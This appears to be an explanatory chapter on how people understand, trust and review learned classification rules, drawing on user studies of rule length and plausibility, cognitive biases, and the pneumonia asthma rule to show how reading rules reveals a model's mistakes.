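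Trees may be easier to understand than rules. Piltaver and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, in which 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees more understandable. However, the survey collected the students' opinions and did not measure how well they could use the models.

How a program displays a tree or rule set can also affect how readable it is. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of a tree on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one is much more comprehensible. The average rating was 2.31 in favour of a coloured diagram over the same tree in plain text, and 1.92 in favour of a tree with four leaves over one with ten. Respondents therefore thought that drawing the tree well mattered slightly more than removing over half of its leaves. However, the comparison favoured the diagram because they had already used that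 style in the earlier tasks.

Researchers have started to study how rules are displayed, separately from what they say. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) varies only the visual representation. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* compares three ways to present a model's estimate of risk from radiotherapy for breast cancer: the rules that apply to the patient, a radar chart of the contributing factors, and a list of those factors with percentages. Participants rated how useful and interpretable each one seemed. These ratings can't replace a test of how well people perform with each format. A list of factors and percentages may look clearer than rules, but without the thresholds nobody could use it to work out the model's answer for the next patient.

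### Whether size alone predicts understanding

In 2000 the machine-learning researcher Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Several studies have since found that size affects comprehension, though how much depends on the task.

When Piltaver and colleagues had people rate 11 whole trees for comprehensibility, the number of leaves predicted the average rating very well, with a correlation of 0.97. But when people used the trees, the depth of the answer mattered most. On the classify task, greater depth slowed people significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, and made no difference when the answer was near the top. All of the trees were small, with at most 11 leaves.

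In a rule list, the counterpart of depth is the number of conditions a person has to check before a rule decides the case. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top, where short rules can deal with them. JRip instead leaves the most common class to the default, so a person has to check that a typical case fails every rule before classifying it. This is quick with the sonar model's two rules, but it would take a while with dozens.

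Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote decision sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over any question. They then estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

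| Change | Medical version | Food version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more defined concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full where the rules use them, instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

New concepts slowed people the most. Adding lines had a small effect, and repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect. People were faster when the rules contained a concept's full definition each time than when the rules defined it once, for example as "high-risk patient", and then used the name. Lage and colleagues suggest that this may be because readers could find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones.

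The table exaggerates the difference between concepts and lines. In the experiment on concepts, participants had to use every concept to reach the answer, so each extra one added work. In the experiment on size, they could often skip an extra line because it didn't apply. This agrees with Piltaver and colleagues' finding on depth, that people's effort depends mainly on the parts of a model they have to use.

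The result on repetition also doesn't show that overlap is harmless. Two rules can share a condition without ever covering the same case, for example if one applies to smokers over 60 and the other to non-smokers over 60. Overlap causes trouble when two rules cover the same case and disagree.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so any difficulty appeared as extra time. The type of question affected both accuracy and time. In the experiment on size, asking about a changed input instead of a prediction added 21 seconds in the medical version and 14 in the food version, and the odds of a correct answer fell by around 80%. That is a much bigger effect than adding eight lines had. People face this type of question in practice when they want to know what a customer would have to change to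 get a different decision.

Alex Freitas, a computer scientist, argued in a 2014 position paper that size should not be the only measure of comprehensibility. Size describes a model's form but not the meaning of its conditions. It also applies to the model as a whole, although a large tree can explain each decision with a short path. Freitas's review led Piltaver and colleagues to test the depth of questions, and their results support the point about individual decisions. Rewarding small size for its own sake may also lead a learner to produce models too crude to be accurate or informative.

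The evidence so far suggests that a model's size is a rough guide to how hard the whole model is to understand, but a much weaker guide to how hard it is to trace one decision. Whether people are more likely to believe a shorter rule is a separate question.

### How many rules a person can inspect

There is no well-tested limit on how many rules people can understand. *Visualizing Rule Sets* suggests that lists of more than about 10 rules can become "surprisingly daunting", because even finding the rules that share certain conditions takes effort and easily leads to mistakes. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents a learner that has a large language model write the rules one at a time. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the test, which the paper describes as "well within the range humans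 can inspect".

For that range they cite interviews at a German plastics manufacturer about a planned assistant for machine operators. The interviewees thought a process engineer, who would want to study the whole model, could deal with at most 15 to 20 rules. They thought the total didn't matter for operators, as long as no more than about four rules applied in any one situation. The data specialists considered 30 to 100 rules highly complex.

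These figures are guesses by a few people. The main study had four interviewees, most participants had not seen this type of model before, and nobody measured how well they could use a model of any given size. The rules also differed from JRip's. Each contained a small formula for predicting a number, such as the pressure in a machine, and the system combined the results of all the rules that applied.

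How a person works out a prediction also depends on the kind of rule. In the system built by Kumar and colleagues, each rule has a weight, and the prediction depends on the sum of a default weight and the weights of all the rules that cover the case. A person has to check every rule and add up the weights of those that apply. With 13 JRip rules, they could stop at the first rule that applied.

The number of attributes may limit what people understand more than the number of rules does. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) reports that domain experts using its rule viewer explored at most one or two attributes at a time. If that reflects a general limit on human reasoning, and not just the viewer's design, people might understand many short rules better than a few long ones. The question is still open. Short rules also tend to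 be broad, and having more rules means more to read before reaching the default.

### When the attributes mean nothing to the reader

The experiment with aliens shows that people can apply rules correctly without knowing anything about the subject. Participants needed only a list of which foods counted as grains and which medicines counted as antibiotics. They understood the rules by the performance-based definition, but they couldn't have said whether the rules were sensible, because they had nothing to compare them with.

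A reader of the sonar model is in much the same position. Given the value of V48, anyone can check whether it is at most 0.0755, but few would notice if a typing error had changed the threshold to 0.755.

Meaningful names help with this. In comparisons by Piltaver and colleagues, a tree with real names for its attributes and classes beat the same tree with random names by 1.54 on the scale from −3 to 3. Familiar names make a tree easier to remember and let readers connect it with what they already know. The test used animals, which everyone knows something about, so the benefit could be smaller when the names are unfamiliar technical terms.

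A condition can be hard to apply even when its name is familiar. "Body mass index is at least 0.2", from the medical list, uses a measure that every doctor knows, but a normal index is around 20 or 25. Presumably someone rescaled the values before training. A doctor who sees an index of 31 in a patient's file can't apply this short rule without knowing how to convert the number. "At risk of depression" has a different problem, because two doctors might disagree about which patients it describes.

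Names make no difference to JRip, which works only with the values, but they do affect a learner that uses outside knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in their datasets with meaningless identifiers, their language-model learner's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. With JRip, the person reading the rules has to supply any outside knowledge, so a designer should restore the original units and add a plain description of each attribute before showing the rules to anyone.

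For some data, even that won't help. Nössig and colleagues learned rules for handwritten digits in which a condition can be that a particular pixel is black. Such a condition could hardly be easier to check, but a reader can learn almost nothing from one pixel about whether the digit is a 3 or an 8.

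## Why people believe some rules and reject others

A person can fully understand a rule and still think it is nonsense. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days. The model is easy to understand and apply, but nobody who knows anything about the weather would believe it.

The odd-even rule lacks justifiability. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that a user's prior knowledge sets. A constraint may concern one attribute, such as the requirement that a higher income never count against a loan applicant. It may also concern several, such as a preference for one group of attributes over another. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) sorts these constraints into a taxonomy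 and introduces a numerical measure of justifiability, which it applies to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company.

A model can be justifiable, meaning that it satisfies every constraint on a list, and still not convince people. For example, the forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today agrees with everyone's experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore define plausibility separately, calling one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right. A designer can check a model against the constraints, but measuring its plausibility requires asking people.

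Heiko Paulheim, one of the three authors, did this with learned rules about the quality of living in cities. Here are three rules that people rated highly and three that they rated poorly:

| Predicted quality of living | Conditions in the highly rated rule | Conditions in the poorly rated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Many events take place there | At least 1 record made there, at least 22 companies or organisations |
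| High | Host of the Summer Olympics | At least 18 bands, more than 1 airline founded there in 2000 |
| Low | African capital | No records made there, average January temperature at most 16 |

All six rules separate the cities well and are easy to apply. None contradicts common knowledge, since a city with a recording industry may well be a pleasant place to live. But readers have no obvious reason to connect the conditions in the poorly rated rules with how pleasant a city is to live in.

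People also tended to trust a rule more when its conditions were related. For example, they would accept that a city offers a high quality of living if it is a European Capital of Culture and home to many book publishers, but the rule seemed less plausible with airlines in place of publishers. Rule learners tend to produce less coherent rules because they often leave out attributes closely related to one already in the rule. In 2014 Paulheim and two colleagues modified a learner to choose attributes partly by how close their names are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The rules became more coherent without a significant loss of accuracy, although this works only when the table has enough attributes to choose from.

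### Rules that separate and rules that describe

The highly rated city rules have one condition each and the others have two, which might suggest that people find short rules more convincing. An old argument for the opposite view draws on a distinction that the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski made in 1983 between discriminative and characteristic rules. Discriminative rules use the fewest conditions that separate the classes, such as "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant". Characteristic rules start from the class and list everything typical of it, such as "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, and has big ears, tusks and a trunk".

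A rule that identifies elephants by their trunks alone is quicker to apply than one that lists more attributes, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn very little from it. A company studying its customers has a similar problem if its rules mention only the one or two attributes that set a group apart.

A learner can get some of the benefits of both by putting more of the typical properties into the "if" part of a rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues show two decision lists for poisonous mushrooms, learned from a UCI table of 8,124 mushrooms. Adding up their rules gives these totals:

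| | Short rules | Long rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Conditions in total | 13 | 35 |
| Poisonous mushrooms covered | 3,916 | 3,916 |
| Edible mushrooms covered | 0 | 0 |

The top rule in the short list has one condition, a foul odour, and covers 2,160 mushrooms. The top rule in the long list covers 2,192 and has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. Both lists also have a rule that covers 72 mushrooms with a green spore print. The spore print is the only condition in the short list's rule, while the long list's rule adds stalk shape, gill spacing, gill size and veil colour.

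The long list comes from an inverted heuristic, which Julius Stecher and colleagues introduced in 2014. It scores a condition by the examples it removes, which favours conditions that lose few positives, whereas an ordinary heuristic scores it by the examples it keeps, which favours conditions that quickly exclude negatives. In the invented growing set, 92% of the examples that condition B keeps are positive, against 60% for condition A, so a heuristic based on purity ranks B higher. The inverted heuristic ranks A higher because 90% of the examples A removes are negative, against 85% for B. Choosing A leaves the rule with 80 negatives to exclude instead of 5, so it will probably need more conditions.

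Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer mushroom rules more convincing, but they did not ask anyone else to compare the two lists. Most people would also immediately accept a foul smell as a reason not to eat a mushroom, but they would probably be slower to accept a white veil as one.

Studies of doctors provide better evidence for longer explanations. In a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred the output of a simple statistical model, which showed how much every attribute counted for or against the diagnosis. Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač later kept their rules short but displayed "supporting factors" beside them, which were other attributes whose values differ greatly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. A designer could add supporting factors to JRip's rules without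 changing their predictions.

### An experiment on length

Fürnkranz and colleagues used CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small tasks, to test whether people generally prefer short rules. In five experiments, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 2,958 judgments, at seven cents each. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths by country, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose these topics because people could follow the rules without special knowledge but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true.

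The main experiment on length used 158 pairs of a shorter and a longer rule. The two rules in each pair covered the same or nearly the same number of examples, and in most pairs they were about equally accurate. Participants did not see these figures. They rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The instructions defined "plausible" with dictionary entries such as "seeming reasonable or probable" and told participants they did not have to check the facts.

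People had to score at least 70% on a quiz to take part. Some questions showed the same rule twice with the conditions in a different order, so the right answer was to have no preference. The researchers also removed anyone who finished a page in under three minutes.

The correlations between rule length and plausibility below are values of Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two sets of values and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people preferred the longer rule. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if length made no difference.

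| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects, and on two they preferred longer ones. The strongest result, for mushrooms, is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis treats all 250 judgments as independent even though they concern the same ten pairs of rules. One or two unusual pairs could therefore have had a large effect.

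Some participants may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". In the sentence "he invited friends and colleagues", the invitation includes people from either group, not only those who belong to both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it makes it cover fewer.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer longer rules because they misread "and". They added quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that no case could satisfy together. Among people who passed the new quiz, the correlation between rule length and preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. The researchers conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference. However, the share of people excluded for failing the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms,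 so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

The survey by Allahyari and Lavesson suggests that how a model's size affects people's understanding depends on what they already know. Students compared whole models, including some from JRip, on two subjects. (Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100 students; Piltaver and colleagues report 50.) The students rated larger models as more understandable for labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller ones for fitting contact lenses, which they knew less about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and attributes help people who can relate them to what they know, and burden others.

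That explanation doesn't easily fit the mushroom result, because most of the CrowdFlower participants were presumably not mushroom experts. But the two studies measured different things, and a person may find one long rule convincing but a large model hard to understand. With only two subjects in the survey, something other than knowledge could also explain the difference.

### Conditions that point the wrong way

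Experts may object to a very short rule if one of its conditions points the wrong way. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used rule learners to screen patients for early dementia. The data were each patient's age, sex and years of education, along with the answers to two standard tests of memory and orientation. A learner called FOCL, which uses the same kind of search as JRip, produced this list:

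1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, predict normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite an address correctly and is over 86, predict normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, predict normal.
4. Otherwise, predict impaired.

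The first rule treats not knowing the date as a sign of health, and the second does the same with slow learning and old age. No neurologist would use this list, but FOCL's lists correctly classified an average of 90.6% of held-out patients over 50 random splits.

Pazzani and colleagues then added monotonicity constraints, which require that a known risk factor never lowers the predicted risk. The user states that more mistakes, greater age and less education each make impairment more likely, and FOCL ignores any condition that contradicts this. Without the constraints, the lists had an average of 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which violated them. With the constraints, the average was 4.30 conditions, none of which violated them, and accuracy was 90.7%, so the absurd conditions had not improved accuracy.

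A learner chooses such conditions for two reasons. Few examples are left towards the end of a rule, so an attribute can seem informative by chance. Several conditions may also have almost the same score, and the learner picks one regardless of which makes sense. Murphy and Pazzani had earlier counted over 25,000 decision trees that fitted a single set of 20 examples.

As a check, Pazzani and colleagues reversed all the constraints, telling FOCL, for example, that older people are less likely to have dementia. Its accuracy was still 88.1%. A designer who looked only at held-out accuracy would see a difference of less than three percentage points between rule lists that agree with medical knowledge and rule lists that contradict it throughout.

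The same group showed experts the rules to learn whether they care about this. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001) covers dementia and a second problem, the risk of intellectual disability. The experts said how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. On average, they were more willing to use the rules learned with the constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others. This is more useful evidence about experts than the CrowdFlower study provides, although it measures only what they said they would do.

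Monotonicity does not guarantee a sensible rule. One of the constrained lists contains the rule "if the patient has more than 17 years of education, predict normal". The direction is correct, since education lowers the risk. But unless an earlier rule applied, the list would classify a professor as normal no matter how many questions she had failed.

JRip has no option for monotonicity constraints, but with two classes a reader can check for violations by hand. If the rules predict the risky class, every condition on a known risk factor should use "at least". Raising the factor can then only make more conditions true, so it can move a patient from the default class to the risky class but never back. The top rule of the diabetes model passes this check.

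### How a reviewer can go wrong

Expectations about direction come from knowledge of the subject, but other influences on how plausible a rule seems have little to do with that knowledge. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty effects from psychology that could distort how people read rules and proposes a remedy for each.

The best known of these biases is the conjunction fallacy. Psychologists describe Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In the original study, 85% of participants chose the second answer. That answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But the added detail fits the description of Linda, and people tend to judge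 probability by resemblance.

The Linda problem is only loosely comparable to judging learned rules, because the extra detail about Linda is part of what people have to predict, whereas an extra condition in a rule is part of the evidence. "If A and B, then C" can be right more often than "if A, then C", which is why rule learners add conditions. Preferring the longer rule is therefore a mistake only if the added condition doesn't improve the rule, as in most of the CrowdFlower pairs. Participants couldn't have known that, because they didn't see the counts.

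When people do see the counts, they tend to use only part of them. In a well-known problem, a large and a small hospital each record the days on which more than 60% of newborns are boys. The small hospital will have more such days, because small samples vary more, but only 22% of people gave that answer. Fürnkranz and colleagues found something similar with rules about films. When participants could see how often each rule was right and how many films it covered, they favoured the rule with the higher share of correct predictions (a correlation of 0.24). The number of films a rule covered had no significant effect (a correlation of −0.08).

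One pair in that experiment shows why the number matters:

| Films that the rule predicts are bad | Covered | Correct | Share correct | Rough 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-language | 995 | 518 | 52% | 49% to 55% |
| English-language, released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% | 40% to 66% |

The ranges, calculated with the usual formula for a proportion, show that the data give no reason to think the narrower rule is better. Kliegr and colleagues recommend displaying such a range and giving counts ("29 of 55") as well as percentages. JRip already prints counts, but a designer would have to calculate the ranges, preferably from held-out data.

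Human reviewers could be less useful as a safeguard if they neglect sample size. People are most overconfident when evidence looks strong but there is little of it. Learners that overfit produce rules backed by this kind of evidence, since the rules are very accurate but only on a handful of examples. Kliegr and colleagues warn that having a person approve rules may therefore fail to solve the problem.

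In an experiment on forensic evidence, people who received weak evidence of guilt became less inclined to believe that the accused was guilty. Because of this weak evidence effect, adding a weak condition to a rule with a strong one might make the rule less convincing. The CrowdFlower results show little sign of this. When separate groups rated how relevant the attributes or conditions were, a rule's plausibility depended mostly on its most relevant one. For mushrooms, plausibility had a correlation of 0.27 with the relevance of the most relevant attribute and −0.11 with the average relevance. People may accept a rule with several conditions that seem unimportant if it also has one that seems important.

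Familiarity could similarly lead people to favour a rule because it mentions something they recognise. Many people in the West say Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of Hong Kong, although Chongqing has far more inhabitants. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how well known each condition in a rule was from the links to its Wikipedia article, and found no significant correlation with plausibility. Such links are only a rough measure of what people recognise, so the question remains open.

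Several of the proposed remedies are cheap:

- To avoid misreadings of "and", write each condition as a full clause ("the odour is foul and the veil is white").
- Show how much each condition contributes, next to the description of its attribute.
- Show evidence against a rule as well as for it. In one study, instructions to consider both sides reduced one-sided arguments from 50% of participants to 27.5%.
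- Ask reviewers to write down why they accept a rule. In a study of clinical judgments, taking notes worked better than teaching people about the bias.

These results come from general psychology, and Kliegr and colleagues stress that the remedies still need testing on learned rules. Some of the advice may also conflict with what experts want. Kliegr and colleagues suggest leaving out weak conditions, but Kononenko's doctors rejected explanations because they contained too little information.

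### Convincing rules can still be wrong

The CrowdFlower study measured what persuades people but left open whether they are persuaded by the right things. It therefore can't justify treating plausibility as a sign of quality and keeping the rules that reviewers like. The participants were not experts, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which participants couldn't judge the truth. The rules in most pairs were also about equally accurate, so there was usually no better rule to find.

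A rule can also be accurate while suggesting the wrong reason. Paulheim and a colleague learned rules about unemployment in the French departments, some using latitude and longitude and others using population and area. All these rules divided the departments in much the same way, into those in mainland France and those overseas, so the data gave no reason to prefer an explanation based on population. A reader might still find a rule about population more meaningful and start to think about how the size of a department affects its job market.

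The rule that predicts a low quality of living in African capitals has a similar weakness. It may describe the cities in the table well, and people rated it highly, but it would make the same prediction for a well-run African capital. Raters could have accepted the rule because it matched a stereotype, and we can't tell from their ratings whether they did.

People can also be wrong to reject a rule. Critics were right to reject the list that treats confusion about the date as a sign of health, which was medically wrong. But Pazzani and colleagues point out that if a contradiction of medical knowledge were necessary for accuracy, it might prompt research to explain it and lead to new insights. To check whether it was necessary, they learned the rules again without the suspicious conditions and compared the accuracy on held-out data. If the accuracy stays the same, the designer can give the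 experts the version they believe.

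## Finding a model's mistakes by reading its rules

In the 1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that acted on it might have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment. The researchers noticed the pattern because one of their models consisted of rules they could read. A neural network trained on the same records had almost certainly learned it too, but nobody could have found it by reading the network.

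### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, from 78 American hospitals. It was part of a project to save money by treating low-risk patients at home. Unlike JRip, the project's rule learner produced rules for both outcomes, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict survival". When rules made conflicting predictions for a patient, the learner combined them by voting. The final rule sets were large, with 90 to 427 rules.

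*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this learner produced a rule, on one of the project's datasets, that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so they usually admitted such patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help early. This care brought their death rate below the average.

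Testing on held-out data could not have exposed this problem. Every patient in the 1997 data, including the 4,352 held out, had been in hospital, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have been right about most of them. Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they state, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), the paper on the rule learner, makes nearly the same assumption. The asthma rule pointed to a group for which this assumption was false, although it sounds reasonable in general.

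Neither of these papers includes the asthma rule, so the story depends on later accounts by Caruana, a member of the team. The pattern itself is better documented. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on the same 14,199 patients, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

The team decided not to use the neural network on patients and went ahead with logistic regression, which gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it. They knew ways to fix how the network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have learned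 that pregnancy lowers the risk.

The accuracy lost by rejecting the neural network for safety depended on the alternative model. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the bad outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives fuller results for what appears to be the same dataset, with 2,287 patients. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851 there and the best network scored 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 1997 study, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

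### Asking clinicians about every rule

The asthma rule was strange enough for anyone to question. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas and colleagues (2019) used the records of intensive-care patients to learn 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. To find less obvious faults, they had fifteen clinicians judge, on a website, whether the patients described by each rule were at higher or lower risk than patients overall.

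The clinicians agreed with the data in most cases. The researchers then studied the rules where the two disagreed most and found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder in the training data. A hidden confounder is a factor outside the rule that distorts the link between the rule's conditions and the outcome.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used the same method for children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether a child will have come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. It has 46 rules, which a statistical filter selected from 96 taken from gradient-boosted trees. The review worked like this:

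1. For each rule, a survey displayed the typical values and the range of each attribute in the rule, both for the patients it covers and for the whole training sample.
2. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the covered patients' chance of success on a five-point scale, from "much higher" to "much lower" than that of the whole sample.
3. The researchers ranked the rules twice, by average rating and by actual success rate, and subtracted one rank from the other.
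4. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that a disagreement with the data counted for more when the clinicians agreed among themselves.

The median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes, or less than half a minute per rule. The average ratings followed the success rates fairly closely (R-squared of 0.66).

The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of the training cases it covered ended in success, so it ranked lowest in the data, but the clinicians ranked it 43rd of 46, counting up from the lowest. The training figure was too low, because the success rate was 20% on held-out cases from the same hospital and 40% at a second hospital. But the clinicians may have been wrong too. Digitale and colleagues suspect that some of them imagined a child who was ready to come off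 the ventilator after only 12 hours, when the rule meant only that the child was still on it at that point. Disagreement with experts can therefore identify rules worth investigating, although the experts aren't always right.

Leaving out the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at the second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799 and made no significant difference at the first. The researchers consider the gain too small to matter clinically. They also found no major errors in their data, so this kind of review will not always reveal something as important as the asthma rule.

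Reviewing rules also takes longer with larger models. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* starts with 3,198 rules from a random forest and filters them to 389 before experts select from them. At the pace of the ventilator survey, rating all 389 would take each expert nearly three hours, compared with a few minutes for a typical JRip model.

### A procedure for reviewing a JRip model

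A reviewer without 25 clinicians can still work through a JRip model systematically.

1. **Check the default rule.** It is easy to skip, but it often decides more cases than any other rule. In a JRip model for pneumonia it would predict survival, so any patient whom no rule covers would count as safe to send home. Ambrosino and colleagues made "high risk" the default instead, because wrongly sending a patient home is the more costly mistake.
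2. **Read the rules with the largest coverage first.** A fault in a broad rule affects the most cases. With three or more classes, keep the order of the rules in mind.
3. **Look at the covered errors.** List the held-out examples that each rule gets wrong and compare them with the ones it gets right, including on attributes that the rule doesn't mention. If most of the errors come from one hospital, for instance, that hospital may record something differently. Three or four errors are too few for this, because they will probably have something in common by chance.
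4. **Ask what would cause the pattern.** The condition may really affect the outcome, but people may also have acted on it, as the doctors did with asthma, or recorded it in a misleading way.
5. **Learn the rules again with other random seeds.** After 20 runs, say, count how often each rule returns. Compare the examples that the rules cover as well as their wording, since two rules with different conditions may pick out nearly the same cases.

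To answer the question about causes, the reviewer needs to know how people collected the data. In the 1997 pneumonia table, a zero could mean that a value was normal or that nobody had recorded it. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero and that none had a rate between 40 and 120. If a learner produced the condition "heart rate is at most 35", it would look like a test for a dangerously slow heart, but nearly all the patients it covered would have normal heart rates.

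Whether to keep a pattern also depends on what the model is for. As Caruana points out, an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. The same pattern is dangerous in a model that helps decide who receives that care.

### Why rules change when accuracy does not

Relearning is necessary because JRip often has to choose between almost equally good conditions. In the invented growing set, condition A keeps 120 positives and 80 negatives, for a gain of 190.2. Suppose condition A2, on a closely related attribute, keeps 119 positives and 79 negatives, for a gain of 188.9. JRip chooses A. If a different seed moves two positives that satisfy only A into the pruning set and replaces them with two that satisfy neither condition, the gain of A falls to 185.9 and JRip chooses A2.

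A will then probably disappear from the rule, because it adds almost nothing once A2 is there. The later conditions can also change, because JRip chooses them from a slightly different group of examples. Later rules can change too, because JRip deletes different examples before learning them. But the accuracy hardly changes, because A and A2 cover nearly the same cases. Adding or removing a correlated column can have the same effect even if the seed stays the same.

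A new split can change a model even more. The two sonar models, for example, have rules for opposite classes but almost the same accuracy.

Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, provide some measurements, though for decision trees and not JRip. They trained trees on five overlapping parts of each of 15 datasets, turned the trees into rules and ranked the attributes by importance. They then calculated how well the rankings from different parts agreed, where 1 means that the order was identical and 0 means that there was no relation. Four of the datasets show how little this has to do with accuracy:

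| Dataset | Accuracy with the ten top-ranked attributes | Agreement between rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothyroid | 97.7% | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin, diagnostic) | 92.1% | 0.36 |
| Breast cancer | 71.1% | 0.41 |
| Contraceptive choice | 55.9% | 0.85 |

The median agreement across all 15 datasets was 0.52, even though any two training sets shared three-quarters of their examples. These figures may exaggerate the instability, because attributes of nearly equal importance can swap places without much change in the rules. Still, the diagnostic breast cancer data show that a model can be right over 90% of the time while the attributes it relies on most vary from one training set to the next.

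Readers should be careful about treating a single JRip rule as a discovery. A rule that appears in one run out of 20 may describe a real pattern, but the data don't support it more strongly than the alternatives, which may suggest different explanations. A rule that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of how the data were split. But new seeds only reshuffle the same examples, so it is better to also relearn the rules on different subsamples or on new data. Caruana and colleagues suggest this for a jump in pneumonia risk at about age 86, which might be real or an artefact of their model.

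A rule that reappears every time the rules are relearned may still be misleading about causes. The asthma pattern appeared in the rules, in logistic regression and in a new model 20 years later, because the doctors' treatment decisions had affected the whole dataset. Relearning can't reveal this kind of fault, though it can reveal patterns that arose by chance in a sample.

### Feature graphs

Comparing 20 versions of a rule set by eye is tedious. Sirocchi and Verda's feature graphs summarise each rule set as a diagram. Each attribute is a circle, and a line joins two attributes that a rule uses together. The line is thicker if both attributes matter to the rule and the rule is a good one.

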